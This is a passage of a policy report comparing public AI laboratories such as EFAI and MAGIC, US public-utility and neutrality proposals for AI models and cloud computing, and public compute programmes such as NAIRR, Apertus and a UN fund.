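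The launch came in December, at a summit in the Élysée Palace. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) announced the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), started by Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland with the Commission. It appears to be the same project under a new name, because it is a non-profit public-private laboratory with the same main sponsors, and it will work on world models, which MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* had listed among the original priorities. A world model predicts how a physical scene will change after an action, such as a robot arm pushing a cup.

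Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* describes two new bodies, a consortium and a laboratory. The participating states are preparing the public consortium, which will hold their computing capacity and admit other countries. It will be a shareholder in the laboratory, a non-profit European company that hires researchers, chooses projects and divides the computing time among them. A committee of scientists and entrepreneurs, serving in a personal capacity, will help to select the laboratory's leaders and set its first research priorities. Keeping ministers out of the choice of projects should help the laboratory move quickly. The Centre for Future Generations thought that requiring consensus had slowed earlier European ventures.

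The French presidency values the first phase's resources at more than a billion euros. Private partners, including the American chip company AMD and Schwarz Digits, the computing arm of a German retail group, account for 800 million of that over five years. Part of it will come as computing time and engineering help, and the founders have not said how much cash the laboratory will receive. The seven states are also considering providing 100 million hours a year on graphics processors for five years. The laboratory should start operating in the second quarter of 2027, about a year later than originally planned.

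The change from "Frontier" to "Future" probably reflects a change in ambition. According to Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży*, the laboratory will develop technology that goes beyond today's large language models, including new learning methods and tools for scientific discovery. That is a reasonable choice for a small institution, since it avoids competing where Europe is losing, but it won't give a ministry a replacement for ChatGPT in 2027. The Centre for Future Generations had also wanted the initiative to concentrate on making AI interpretable, robust and controllable, but Libnanews doesn't list those aims among the laboratory's research directions.

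Other European projects are closer to the original aim. In June 2026 the Commission chose a consortium called EUROPA to build an openly available language model with more than 400 billion weights, covering all 24 official EU languages (Pala, 2026, *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model*). Germany has a separate €125 million programme to create frontier laboratories in Europe (TechCentral.ie, 2026, *Germany allocates €125m to pan-European AI lab effort*). Europe is dividing money that the original plan would have concentrated, although several attempts may be safer than one while nobody knows which approach will work.

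### The budgets beside 725 billion dollars

In *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, Tom's Hardware (2026) added up the four companies' investment plans for the year. The table converts the European budgets at 1.165 dollars to the euro. It spreads EFAI's first phase over five years, the period of the private pledge, and assumes Germany spends its money in one year.

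| Project | Announced or requested | Dollars a year | Share of $725 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN for AI | €30–35 billion over three years | 11.7–13.6 billion | 1.6–1.9% |
| EFAI | More than €1 billion | 0.23 billion | 0.03% |
| German programme | €125 million | 0.15 billion | 0.02% |

At this rate, the four companies invest as much as EFAI's entire first phase in about 14 hours. Even the CERN for AI budget, which no government has agreed to pay, is less than the average company in the group invests in three months. A European laboratory therefore can't expect to run as many large experiments or serve as many people as these companies do.

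But the 725 billion dollars overstates the cost of a frontier model, because it covers four companies that duplicate one another's work and includes data centres that rent computing to other businesses, machines that answer customers' requests, and Amazon's warehouses. The National's *'Don't be a spectator'* (2026) gives a narrower figure of 450 billion dollars for AI investment by five American companies, the same four and Oracle. The CERN for AI would spend about 3 per cent of that. Neither group includes OpenAI or Anthropic, which built some of the strongest models of 2026, but both rent computing from companies in those groups.

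Computing time gives a better idea of what EFAI could train. Its 100 million processor-hours a year would keep about 11,400 chips running without a break. If each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, as assumed earlier for the FRONTIER Act's threshold, the yearly total is:

10⁸ hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is about twice as much computing as Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5. Divided equally among 20 projects, it would give each slightly more than Kimi K2.5 needed. So a laboratory with 0.03 per cent of the companies' money could still do serious research. The calculation is generous, because older chips in public supercomputers may be several times slower. Libnanews adds that much depends on whether the laboratory can use enough processors together for its largest experiments, and the states haven't yet committed the computing hours.

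A fixed budget also covers less frontier development each year. The Centre for Future Generations says the cost of developing a frontier model grows by a factor of 3.5 each year. If that continued, a sum that paid for one such model at the start would cover 29 per cent of one after a year and 8 per cent after two. EFAI's five-year pledge is therefore much better suited to research into new methods than to keeping up with OpenAI.

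### Does another laboratory speed up the race?

A new competitor gives the existing ones a reason to hurry. It bids for the same chips and engineers, and if it publishes a cheaper way to train models, everyone else can use that method. In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, Pataki and Reddel warn that catching up will cost more the longer Europe waits. Such reasoning keeps a race going. President Macron told the December summit that Europeans could win the race and wanted to, according to Boursorama's *Huit géants industriels européens s'engagent sur des projets* (2026).

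Supporters reply that a public laboratory would have different incentives. The Centre for Future Generations thinks non-profit status would shield researchers from the pressure to "release or perish". Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey argue that safety depends on decisions made during training and testing, such as rewarding a model for honesty, in which customers have no say. A partnership of democracies might make these decisions more carefully, though Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey concede that it would not be "safety-leaning by default". Politicians who have spent billions to reduce dependence will also want the laboratory to produce a model.

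EFAI is too small to affect OpenAI's schedule unless it makes an important discovery. A laboratory with 35 billion euros could provide a better fallback, but it would also intensify the race more because of its size. That risk might be worth taking if the laboratory's members agreed beforehand to delay any model that failed its safety tests, even if a rival had already released a similar one.

Distributed training could also make limits on AI harder to enforce. MIRI's draft treaty would restrict research on training across scattered sites because such training makes secret projects easier to hide, but a bridge-power partnership would pay people to improve those methods. If governments later wanted to limit large training runs, inspectors could no longer assume that each run happened in one big building.

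MAGIC would address the race by banning competing projects. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* accepts that a monopoly could reduce racing and leave more time to deal with AI that doesn't pursue its developers' aims. But the ban would bind only the countries that join it, so, like MIRI's treaty, it would fail without the United States or China. MAGIC would also need much the same chip tracking and inspections as the treaty, along with an agreement on who runs the only legal laboratory.

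### Publishing from a secure site

CERN works with researchers of more than 100 nationalities and has little reason to fear that they will take its results home. At an AI laboratory, one visitor with access to the model weights could steal most of what the members had paid for. The Centre for Future Generations expects the European laboratory to attract spies and thieves and wants it to take on security-sensitive work, but still recommends mixed-nationality teams like CERN's. Forethought notes that a project involving more countries could find it harder to keep secrets than one run by the United States alone.

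Linking data centres makes this worse because, in the method described above, every site holds a full copy of the model. A partnership with eight sites is therefore only as secure as the least secure of them. Members could confine training to a few well-guarded sites, but would then lose some of the computing power that made the partnership possible.

The usual reply is that a laboratory could publish its science while keeping the weights of its strongest system private. It could release smaller models, safety tests and ways of finding a model's hidden faults. Other researchers would get much of what they need, but the laboratory might also have to withhold some research, since a paper that explains how a model learned to find software flaws may help someone else train one.

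EFAI has promised open science but also wants to create companies from its results. These aims will conflict the first time a team has something valuable, because investors pay less for a start-up whose main invention is free to download. Libnanews reports that EFAI's founders have not settled the licences for its findings, models or weights. World models and scientific simulation look less dangerous to publish than a hacking model, so security may give EFAI little reason to withhold results in its early years, and commercial interests could well be the first reason it does.

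### Who would control a single laboratory?

This worry applies mainly to MAGIC. The other designs would spread power a little more widely by adding a developer to a field dominated by American and Chinese companies. MAGIC would put all advanced AI work in one laboratory and make it illegal elsewhere, so members would have no independent laboratory to check its safety claims against. A faction that captured its governing board would control the most powerful AI, and a technical mistake at the laboratory would affect everyone. Forethought lists the abuse of power and slower innovation among the drawbacks of centralising AGI development rather than leaving it to regulated private companies.

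Defenders can answer that power is already concentrated. A few company boards decide how to train the strongest models, and in June the US government cut off foreign users by sending one letter. A body answerable to many governments, with a duty to share the benefits fairly, would at least give other countries a formal say. This is partly convincing, but a private company today has rivals and can be sued or broken up by its government, whereas it is hard to see which court could break up MAGIC.

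Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively favours a coalition of democracies that includes the United States. This would be more feasible than a UN project and make fewer concessions to authoritarian governments, but it would have less legitimacy, and China would be less likely to join, which could lead to racing or even conflict. Giving every member a veto may make the laboratory too slow to be useful, but under majority voting a member could help pay for a model whose release it opposed.

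### American chips in a European laboratory

Europe's laboratory can go ahead without the United States only as long as it can get American technology. AMD is one of EFAI's founding partners, and the US government already restricts which countries may buy advanced chips. At the December summit, von der Leyen said that both the United States and China had limited access to advanced technology over the past year. A joint model would protect Europe from an order like the one of 12 June, since nobody in the US government could switch it off. A ban on chip exports would act more slowly, because the laboratory could keep running its existing machines but would struggle to train the next model.

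Europe has some leverage because makers of advanced chips depend on ASML's machines. According to Boursorama, ASML and Mistral AI also plan to build European computing capacity for frontier models. But neither ASML's machines nor the planned capacity would give Europe a substitute for Nvidia's or AMD's processors. A country such as Kenya would have no comparable leverage if it joined an Airbus for AI, and would depend on its partners as well as on the United States.

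## Public-utility rules for models and cloud computing

A government that can't build a substitute for a company's models or data centres can still limit how the company treats its customers. Utility law usually leaves the equipment privately owned but regulates whom the owner must serve, what it may charge and which related businesses it may enter. Several American lawyers and former officials want to extend this law from railways, telephones and electricity to AI models and cloud computing. A single legislature could do that without waiting for other countries.

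### Why governments regulated railways, telephones and electricity

In the 1860s the US government gave railway companies land and long-term loans to build lines across the continent, and many small towns ended up with only one line. According to Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025), a farmer in such a town might pay twice as much per unit of weight to ship goods a short distance to Chicago as others paid to ship goods farther on a route where railways competed. Large customers got much better terms, and *Why The Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* (Nie, Skeadas and colleagues, 2025) reports that Standard Oil secretly received rebates of up to 50 per cent.

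Congress responded with the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, which required railways to publish their prices and keep them reasonable, banned undue preference for any customer and created the first federal regulatory agency. Some railways also had stakes in the companies whose goods they carried, and could favour those companies over competitors. In 1906 Congress banned railways from carrying those companies' goods, with one exception.

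The telephone industry had a similar conflict of interest. Lawrence's *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?* describes how the Bell System, run by AT&T, controlled more than 85 per cent of local telephone service and 82 per cent of the telephone equipment market. Bell did not let customers attach other companies' devices to its lines. Regulators began to overturn that restriction in 1968, and in 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies.

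Running two sets of electric wires down every street would cost more than running one, so American states commonly gave a single company a monopoly in each area. In return, the company had to serve everyone there at prices approved by a state commission.

### Does AI share these grounds?

Training a leading AI model is a fixed cost that can reach hundreds of millions of dollars, while serving one more customer costs little by comparison. But high fixed costs don't always lead to monopoly. Lawrence, who was policy director of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, points out that the United States has three large mobile networks, each with its own expensive equipment. He credits competition between the operators, rather than rules that made them share facilities, with encouraging regular upgrades.

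There are also few suppliers. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) cites estimates by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that Anthropic took 40 per cent of spending on model access through APIs in 2025, OpenAI 27 per cent and Google 21 per cent. But OpenAI had half the market at the end of 2023. A natural monopoly, such as the only railway through a town, would not lose almost half its share in two years. Ramzanali and Rajan reply that AI may become a "serial monopoly", in which each leader dominates for a few months and can do lasting damage in that time. That could happen, but the market shares suggest that early leads have been hard to keep.

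Many customers depend on these suppliers. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, say that nine out of ten companies in a 2025 group at the start-up incubator Y Combinator were building their business around AI, and that nearly all of them relied on the three leading developers. However, an application can use several models at once, unlike a house, which normally has one power cable.

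The case for public-utility rules is stronger for cloud computing. Amazon has 29 per cent of cloud revenues, Microsoft 20 per cent and Google 13 per cent, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Why the Cloud Needs Competition*. American air travel is about as concentrated, and the government stopped regulating its fares decades ago, so market share alone doesn't establish the need for regulation. Cloud customers also find it hard to switch providers. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Why and How to Regulate Cloud Computing* gives the example of a developer who accepts free credits from Amazon, builds software with Amazon's own tools, and then has to pay to move the data elsewhere. Nie and colleagues add that computing power is uniform and easy to meter, like electricity. Search engines and social media, by contrast, tailor their service to each user, which has made it harder for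 states to regulate them as utilities.

### A start-up with a rival for a supplier

To compare the rules, suppose a start-up sells a tool for drafting contracts and pays $15 a month per user for access to a model. The model costs its owner $6 per user, and the owner sells its own contract tool for $14. Building and supporting either tool costs another $3 per user.

The start-up needs $18 per user to break even, so it would lose $4 per user if it matched its supplier's price. The supplier's total cost is $9, so it makes $5 per user at that price. Lawyers call this a price squeeze, and the start-up has little recourse under American antitrust law. Narechania and Sitaraman cite a 2009 case in which internet providers complained that AT&T charged them high wholesale prices while selling its own service cheaply. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because AT&T had no duty to deal with them in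 the wholesale market.

The owner may not want to squeeze the start-up, though, because it earns $9 from each user the start-up serves and only $5 from each user of its own tool. A squeeze is profitable if the lower price attracts many more users, or if the owner can raise the price once the start-up is gone. Customers get a cheaper tool until the price goes up.

**Nondiscrimination** would require the owner to treat its own tool like the start-up's. Billing its own division $15 for access would change nothing, because the division would report a loss of $4 while the company as a whole still made $5. The regulator would have to check whether the tool could break even at its current price if access really cost $15. It couldn't, so the owner would have to raise the tool's price to at least $18 or cut the price of access to $11 or less, and only the cut would help customers.

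**Structural separation** would require the model's owner to sell its contract tool to another company. The buyer would also have to pay $15 for access to the model, so it couldn't keep selling the tool for $14. Competition would be fair, but the model's owner could still charge both companies $15, and customers would pay at least $18. Narechania and Sitaraman see equal-treatment rules as a complement to separation because a separated supplier can still favour some customers or set prohibitive prices.

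**Interoperability** would make it easier to change suppliers, provided a comparable model exists. Suppose another developer offers one for $10 and the start-up has 2,000 users. Switching would save $10,000 a month. If adapting the software cost $120,000, the start-up would need a year to recover the money. With a common interface, the cost might fall to $20,000, which it would recover in two months. After switching, the start-up could match the $14 price and make $1 per user.

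**Rate regulation** would set the price of access directly. If the regulator chose $8, the start-up's cost would fall to $11.

| Rule | Start-up pays for access | Start-up's total cost | Price of the owner's tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $15 | $18 | $14 |
| Nondiscrimination, owner cuts access price | $11 | $14 | $14 |
| Nondiscrimination, owner raises tool price | $15 | $18 | $18 |
| Structural separation | $15 | $18 | At least $18, under a new owner |
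| Interoperability | $10, to another supplier | $13 | $14 |
| Rate regulation | $8 | $11 | $14 or less |

### Setting the rate

Regulators of electricity companies usually start with the revenue a company needs to cover its costs and pay its investors:

required revenue = operating cost + depreciation + taxes + (allowed rate of return × invested capital)

Invested capital is what the company has spent on equipment, minus the depreciation it has already charged. Suppose the model's owner has a million users and has just bought $240 million worth of chips. It spends $32 million a year on operations and taxes, and spreads the cost of the chips over six years, or $40 million a year. These costs come to $72 million, which is the $6 per user per month in the example. An allowed return of 10 per cent adds $24 million:

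($32 million + $40 million + $24 million) ÷ (1 million users × 12 months) = $8

But if new chips make the old ones uncompetitive after three years, depreciation doubles to $80 million and the rate rises to $11.33. The start-up's total cost is then $14.33, so it loses money again at a price of $14. Its survival therefore depends on an accountant's estimate of how long a chip will last. For a power station that runs for 40 years, a three-year error would change the annual charge by only about 8 per cent.

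Training runs are harder still, because some of them fail. State commissions ask whether an investment was prudent, meaning reasonable given what the company knew when it made the decision. If a failed $60 million run was prudent, customers pay for it. If the commission disallows the cost of failed runs, the developer bears it but can earn only 10 per cent on its successes. A developer whose $60 million runs succeed half the time would have to recover $120 million from each success to break even. Under those terms it would probably stop taking risks.

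The formula also rewards a company for owning more equipment, since its profit grows with invested capital. Rates can also go out of date quickly. If running costs fell tenfold every two years, the pace cited earlier for training costs, the owner's cost would fall from $6 to about $1.90 in a year. Customers would still pay $8 until the commission lowered the rate.

Narechania and Sitaraman describe rate regulation as a traditional tool, but their suggestions for AI focus on equal access and published, uniform prices. That focus seems wise for models. Rate regulation might suit basic cloud computing better, although ageing chips would still be a problem.

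### The AI Neutrality proposal

Ramzanali and Rajan want a nondiscrimination rule for AI models, similar to the net neutrality rules that stopped broadband companies from blocking or slowing lawful content. Their sample bill adapts wording from the Communications Act of 1934.

The bill would cover anyone who offers a foundation model in the United States, along with the owners of any company that does. A foundation model is normally a large general-purpose model, but the bill's definition includes any AI component that uses statistical or similar techniques to turn inputs into outputs. Read literally, that would cover a spam filter sold by a three-person company, so Congress would need a narrower definition. Ramzanali and Rajan are mainly concerned with closed models sold through APIs, and with open-weight models only if their licences let the developer discriminate.

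Developers could not discriminate unreasonably between "similarly situated" customers in price, speed, reliability or access to new versions. This rule would also cover customers in which the developer has invested. OpenAI's start-up fund, for example, has a stake in the legal software company Harvey, so OpenAI could not give Harvey better terms than Harvey's competitors. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Net Neutrality for AI* explains that developers could still charge more for faster service if they treated all customers who bought it alike.

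The bill also bans some specific practices:

- giving affiliated companies priority when computing power is scarce
- charging customers for switching models or using several at once
- using confidential information from a customer's application to compete with it
- bundling model access with a product that isn't needed to provide it

The last ban could stop a developer from selling one subscription that includes both a model and a coding tool, even if customers liked the combination and competitors could buy the model on equal terms.

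Developers would have to publish all their prices, discounts and policies on refusing service. They could still refuse to serve foreign adversaries and companies on government sanctions or security lists, obey laws and court orders, and protect against fraud, illegal activity and security incidents.

Ramzanali and Rajan leave open who would enforce the rule. They suggest the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Federal Communications Commission or a new digital regulator, and would consider letting state attorneys general and private companies sue. A start-up that loses access to the main model it uses may run out of money before a court hears the case. The enforcer would therefore need the power to restore service temporarily, which the sample bill doesn't yet provide.

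### Anthropic and Windsurf

Ramzanali and Rajan's main example is Windsurf, a start-up whose coding tool used a version of Anthropic's Claude by default. In April 2025 OpenAI began talks to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion, and in early May the press reported a deal. Within a month, before any official announcement, Anthropic gave Windsurf less than five days' notice that it would end the start-up's direct access to several Claude models. Some frustrated users moved to competing tools.

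Anthropic said it was "prioritizing capacity for sustainable partnerships", and its co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Both reasons make commercial sense, since a supplier short of computing power will want to save it for customers who are likely to stay, and few companies want to help their main competitor improve a product. But Anthropic was also selling its own coding tool, Claude Code, so it stood to gain if Windsurf became less attractive.

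Ramzanali and Rajan say their rule would have prevented the cut-off. The sample bill makes no exception for scarce capacity. Under it, Anthropic could have rationed Claude, but not in a way that favoured Claude Code over Windsurf. Its better defence would be that a company about to join OpenAI was not "similarly situated" to an independent customer, a term the bill doesn't define. Given the bill's purpose, a court would probably side with Windsurf, but the outcome is far from certain.

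A milder rule requiring Anthropic to give six months' notice might have prevented much of the harm. Windsurf could have tested other models and warned its users, and Anthropic would not have had to supply OpenAI indefinitely. The same rule would have suited OpenAI's withdrawal from Cursor after SpaceX bought Cursor's parent company.

OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf never went through. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and other leaders in a $2.4 billion deal, and Cognition, another maker of coding tools, bought the rest of the company. By late 2025 Windsurf offered more than 20 models, and the default was built on Claude. The episode shows that a supplier can disrupt a customer's business very quickly, but it is weaker evidence that the supplier can decide who wins the market.

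### Separating clouds from models

*How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) proposes stricter rules for cloud providers, under which a company could not own both a public cloud and the AI models or applications that run on it. Amazon would have to separate its cloud business, Amazon Web Services, from the models and software that depend on it, and the resulting companies could not share staff or directors. Ramzanali argues that shareholders might benefit, since some investors think the parts would be worth more separately.

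The strongest evidence for separation comes from an FTC investigation, which found that a large cloud provider had given a start-up lower priority for scarce chips in order to serve a model developer it had partnered with. Cloud providers have a similar conflict of interest whenever they rent computing power to a company whose models compete with their own. Narechania and Sitaraman would let companies keep combining chip design and cloud computing for now, because it is unclear whether the combination improves the service.

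Ramzanali would also require cloud providers to treat customers equally and to move their data to another provider without a fee. He would ban free credits, as well as discounts for customers who commit to spending large sums. These offers tie customers to one provider, but the ban would hurt start-ups that use the credits to get through their first months.

His rules exempt private clouds, which companies build for their own use. Meta could therefore keep training models in its own data centres. The exemption is practical, but it gives a company that both sells cloud computing and builds models a reason to stop renting computing power to others, which would leave less available to rent.

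The remaining measures concern security. Cloud providers would have to check the identity of foreign customers, and citizens or companies from hostile countries could not own 25 per cent or more of a provider. The government would also designate the cloud as critical infrastructure.

Nie and colleagues would start with state utility commissions, which would enforce equal treatment, open pricing and interoperability. But a customer in Ohio may use a data centre in Virginia, so providers could face conflicting state rules. A federal law therefore seems more suitable. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has successfully applied public-utility law to a new industry in decades.

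### State commissions and the power supply

State utility commissions already influence AI by regulating the companies that supply data centres with electricity, though they don't regulate the data centres themselves. *The Hidden Regulators*, from NYU's Center on Technology Policy, identifies five kinds of authority: making rules, setting rates, granting permits, planning and advising. These powers let a commission affect where a data centre goes, how much its electricity costs and sometimes whether it gets built.

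The main dispute is over who pays for new power stations and lines. In Louisiana, the utility Entergy is building three gas plants for a Meta data centre. Harvard Magazine's *How AI Could Be Raising Your Energy Bill* (2025) reports that Entergy intends to include the cost in all its customers' rates. Entergy says a 15-year contract with Meta will cover the expense, but it has kept the terms secret. Gas plants often run for much longer than 15 years, so other customers could have to pay the rest. Harvard ELI's *Extracting Profits from the Public* (2025), which reviewed nearly 50 commission proceedings, casts doubt on utilities' assurances that data centres don't raise other people's bills.

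Idaho has a stricter law. Any new customer that needs more than 50 megawatts must have a contract approved by the commission (Glosser, 2026, *How State Utility Regulators Are Shaping AI Infrastructure Deployment*). The customer must pay its full share of the cost of the new equipment and provide financial security in case it leaves early. In early 2026, 27 states had bills pending on large electricity customers.

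These rules protect households from paying for AI companies' mistakes, but they don't govern what a data centre computes or whom its owner serves. The cluster calculated earlier for a training run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 45 megawatts and could fall just below Idaho's limit. Commissions' public records might still help an inspectorate find large data centres.

| | AI Neutrality | Ramzanali's cloud rules | State commissions |
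|---|---|---|---|
| What is controlled? | Terms of access to models | Cloud companies' ownership, terms of service and security | Electricity supply and rates |
| Who controls it? | An enforcer still to be chosen | Congress and federal agencies | Each state |
| Who gets access? | Comparable customers on equal terms | Comparable customers, who can also move their data | In Idaho, large customers that pay their full share |
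| How is compliance checked? | Published prices and policies | Ownership records and published prices | Hearings and company filings |
| What if a major power stays out? | The rule still applies to sales in the United States | The rules still apply to providers in the United States | Data centres may move elsewhere |

The neutrality bill might protect a French start-up that buys access from an American developer, because the sample text does not limit its protection to American customers. It would not have helped on 12 June, because Anthropic was obeying a government order and the bill lets developers comply with the law. Europe could base its own rule on the Digital Markets Act, which bans large platforms from favouring their own services. Ramzanali and Wheeler note that the European Commission recently decided not to extend the act to generative AI.

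### Incumbents, innovation and falling prices

Utility rules can entrench the companies they are meant to restrain. Large developers can afford lawyers and compliance staff more easily than small ones, and published prices make it easier for competitors to match each other's prices. Neither the neutrality bill nor Ramzanali's cloud rules exempt small companies. A new developer that offered its first big customer a special discount would have to publish it and might have to give comparable customers the same deal. Ramzanali argues that cloud computing has no meaningful small companies, but many model developers are small, so the neutrality bill should exempt developers below a certain size.

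Narechania and Sitaraman reply that waiting also helps incumbents. Regulators know little about a new technology at first, and by the time they understand it, the industry may be powerful enough to block them. Antitrust cases come after the damage and deal with one company at a time. Open-weight models offer customers another choice, but they still depend on the same few suppliers of chips and cloud computing.

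The history of the telephone is evidence against critics' further worry that regulation will slow innovation, at least for products that connect to a network. Regulators began to open Bell's lines to other companies' equipment, which led to inventions such as the answering machine and the modem. Lawrence reports that Bell's local companies bought 92 per cent of their equipment from AT&T's own manufacturer in 1982, but only 58 per cent four years later. The number of high-quality patents from Bell Laboratories did not fall after the break-up, although many people had feared it would.

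This evidence supports equal access for applications more than it supports control over the models they run on. Telephone networks improved once or twice a decade, while OpenAI went from GPT-1 to GPT-4 in five years. Developers could still profit from a better model under an equal-access rule, but if a regulator set their rates badly, they could lose much of their reason to train one.

Competition from cheap models such as DeepSeek's R1 may lower prices faster than a commission can, which is another argument against rate regulation. But a price squeeze depends on the difference between what the start-up pays its supplier and what the supplier charges for its own competing tool. If every figure in the contract example fell by half, the start-up would still lose money on each user. Cheaper models solve the problem only if the start-up can switch to one that is good enough.

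### When a supplier should refuse

A duty to serve everyone on equal terms could conflict with the need to keep dangerous models away from some people. When Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, it excluded other companies that also had software to defend. Under the neutrality bill, an excluded security company could argue that it was similarly situated to one of those partners. Anthropic could cite the exception for malicious activity and security incidents, but the bill doesn't specify how much evidence Anthropic would need.

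If the exception is too narrow, a developer may have to serve someone it reasonably distrusts, but if it is too broad, the developer can refuse to serve a competitor by calling it a security risk. A useful safeguard would be to hold the developer's own products to the same standard. If a hacking function is too dangerous to sell to a rival for use in its security tool, the developer should have to explain why its own tool can offer that function.

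Cloud providers also face disputes over refusing service. Nie and colleagues criticise Amazon for suspending the social network Parler after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, because they think private companies should not decide alone which services people can use. Amazon said Parler could not effectively remove posts that incited violence. A utility rule would need to specify which unlawful or dangerous conduct justifies a refusal, and who decides whether the customer is responsible.

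Identity checks can partly reconcile a duty to serve the public with the need to keep out dangerous users. Banks serve the public while verifying their customers, and cloud providers could do the same. But verifying a customer's identity doesn't reveal what they will do with a model. For the most dangerous functions, a developer should be able to refuse access first and justify the decision to a regulator within days. A wrongly refused company would lose some business in the meantime, but an attacker given access by mistake could do irreversible damage.

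## Public computing power and public models

Utility rules leave customers dependent on a private supplier, so a regulator has to keep checking that supplier's prices and its reasons for refusing customers. A government can instead provide the service itself, as a public option. Private companies can still sell what they like, but their customers can switch to the public service.

The start-up in the contract-drafting example paid $15 a month per user for access to a model that cost its owner $6. Suppose a public data centre ran a comparable open-weight model and charged $8. The start-up's total cost would fall from $18 to $11, the same as under rate regulation, and no commission would have to examine the private owner's accounts. But the public model would have to be good enough at drafting contracts, and the data centre would need enough capacity for everyone who wanted to switch. If $8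 did not cover the centre's costs, taxpayers would bear the loss.

### Three tests for public AI

A white paper by the Public AI Network (2024), a coalition that campaigns for public investment in AI, defines "public AI" by three features. Public access means everyone can use the essential capabilities, free or at cost. The network argues that publishing the code is not enough, because people may still lack money or a model that works in their language. Public accountability gives the public ultimate control over development, for example through a regulator or a public institution. The third feature, permanent public goods, requires lasting funding and protection against private companies taking over what the public paid for.

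These tests exclude many arrangements. A ministry that buys ChatGPT subscriptions for every school widens access, but it has no say in how OpenAI develops the model, and access ends with the contract. GLM-5.3 is free to download, but the public has no say over Z.ai's next model. A model that a government builds only for its intelligence service fails the access test.

The network's economic argument is that large AI models tend towards natural monopoly. If a dominant supplier raises its price or has an outage, every business that depends on it suffers, whereas a public option would guarantee a dependable service at a known price. Market shares have changed rapidly since 2023, which makes the claim about monopoly doubtful.

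A better argument for public models concerns people whom the market serves badly. In November 2026 the UN's Scientific Panel reported large performance gaps in many underrepresented languages. In some of them, users can also get past a model's safety protections more easily, according to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. A company has little commercial reason to fix these problems for a language whose two million speakers are poor. A public developer could make it a priority, and the Public AI Network points to Singapore's SEA-LION project, which builds models for underrepresented languages. According to Berliner Zeitung, Vukosi Marivate, a panel member from the University of Pretoria, said that more than 1,000 languages already have the basis for catching up.

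### From donated computing time to a finished model

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024, led by the National Science Foundation. Federal agencies contribute time on public supercomputers, while companies including Nvidia and Microsoft donate computing time, software and cloud credits. American researchers and teachers apply with a project, and successful applicants get free access. By autumn 2025 the pilot had supported about 600 projects and 6,000 students. In 2023 a federal task force had asked for $2.6 billion over six years. In 2025 the foundation offered up to $35 million over five years for a centre to run the resource, which is enough to start administering it but not to buy much computing.

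California's CalCompute is still a plan. The state's frontier AI law of September 2025 provides for a 14-member consortium to design a public cloud, preferably at the University of California. The law doesn't specify how many chips the cloud should have, and its CalCompute provisions take effect only if the legislature funds them. The consortium's report, due by 1 January 2027, is supposed to recommend how to choose users and projects.

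The European gigafactories would be far larger. In 2025 the European Commission planned up to five, each with about 100,000 advanced chips, and wanted to raise €20 billion for them. It received 76 expressions of interest from 16 countries. Public and private investors would share the cost, so a gigafactory would be only partly a public option. The EU's smaller "AI factories", built around public supercomputers, already offer free computing time to European start-ups and small companies.

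In September 2025 Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology and its national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model with versions of 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They trained it on 15 trillion text fragments from more than 1,000 languages, and about 40 per cent of the data was not in English. They also published the code and documented the data, so Apertus is open-source rather than just open-weight. Anyone can download it, and the licence allows commercial use.

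Apertus comes close to passing the network's tests. Its developers can't withdraw it, and they are public institutions, although Swiss voters have only indirect control over them. People without suitable chips still need someone to run the larger version for them. The model was closer in ability to the open models of 2024 than to the leading models of its time. That may be enough for translating official letters or searching an archive, but it wouldn't put much pressure on OpenAI's prices. Apertus will also become outdated quickly unless someone pays for successors.

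### Regional pools and a global fund

Most countries have no programme of this kind. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion piece, puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75 per cent, China's at 15 and the European Union's at about 5, which leaves about 5 per cent for all other countries. Only 32 countries host specialised AI data centres, according to an Oxford University study cited in TechRadar's *The UK's AI strategy is missing one crucial piece*.

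Participants at the Bridgetown summit in November suggested shared regional pools of chips, an idea that is still only a proposal. Governments, businesses and philanthropies would work together to give each country a basic level of computing power, Xinhua reported.

Some of the money could come from a Global Fund for AI, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres outlined in the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). He suggested initial funding of $1 billion to $3 billion. In New Delhi in February 2026, he set a target of $3 billion, which he described as "less than one per cent of the annual revenue of a single tech company" (Global Issues' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026)).

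Guterres's plan sorts countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" (tier 0) to "AI developers" (tier 4). A typical tier 0 country has unreliable electricity and internet connections, few specialists and no national AI strategy. In 2024, 59 per cent of UN members and 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no such strategy. The fund would start with the lowest two tiers and pay for a "minimum irreducible" capacity, meaning enough skills, data, computing and reusable models for a country to test some applications and write informed rules. Guterres hoped to move a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 within two to four years.

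A steering committee of donors, UN bodies, representatives of the recipients and other interested parties would run the fund, and independent experts would assess projects. Countries could receive money in instalments as they met agreed targets, just as they do from the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. The UN counts 92 countries as vulnerable because they are very poor, landlocked or small islands. If they shared $3 billion equally, each would get about $33 million. That could pay for a national AI centre and a good deal of training, but not for a large data centre.

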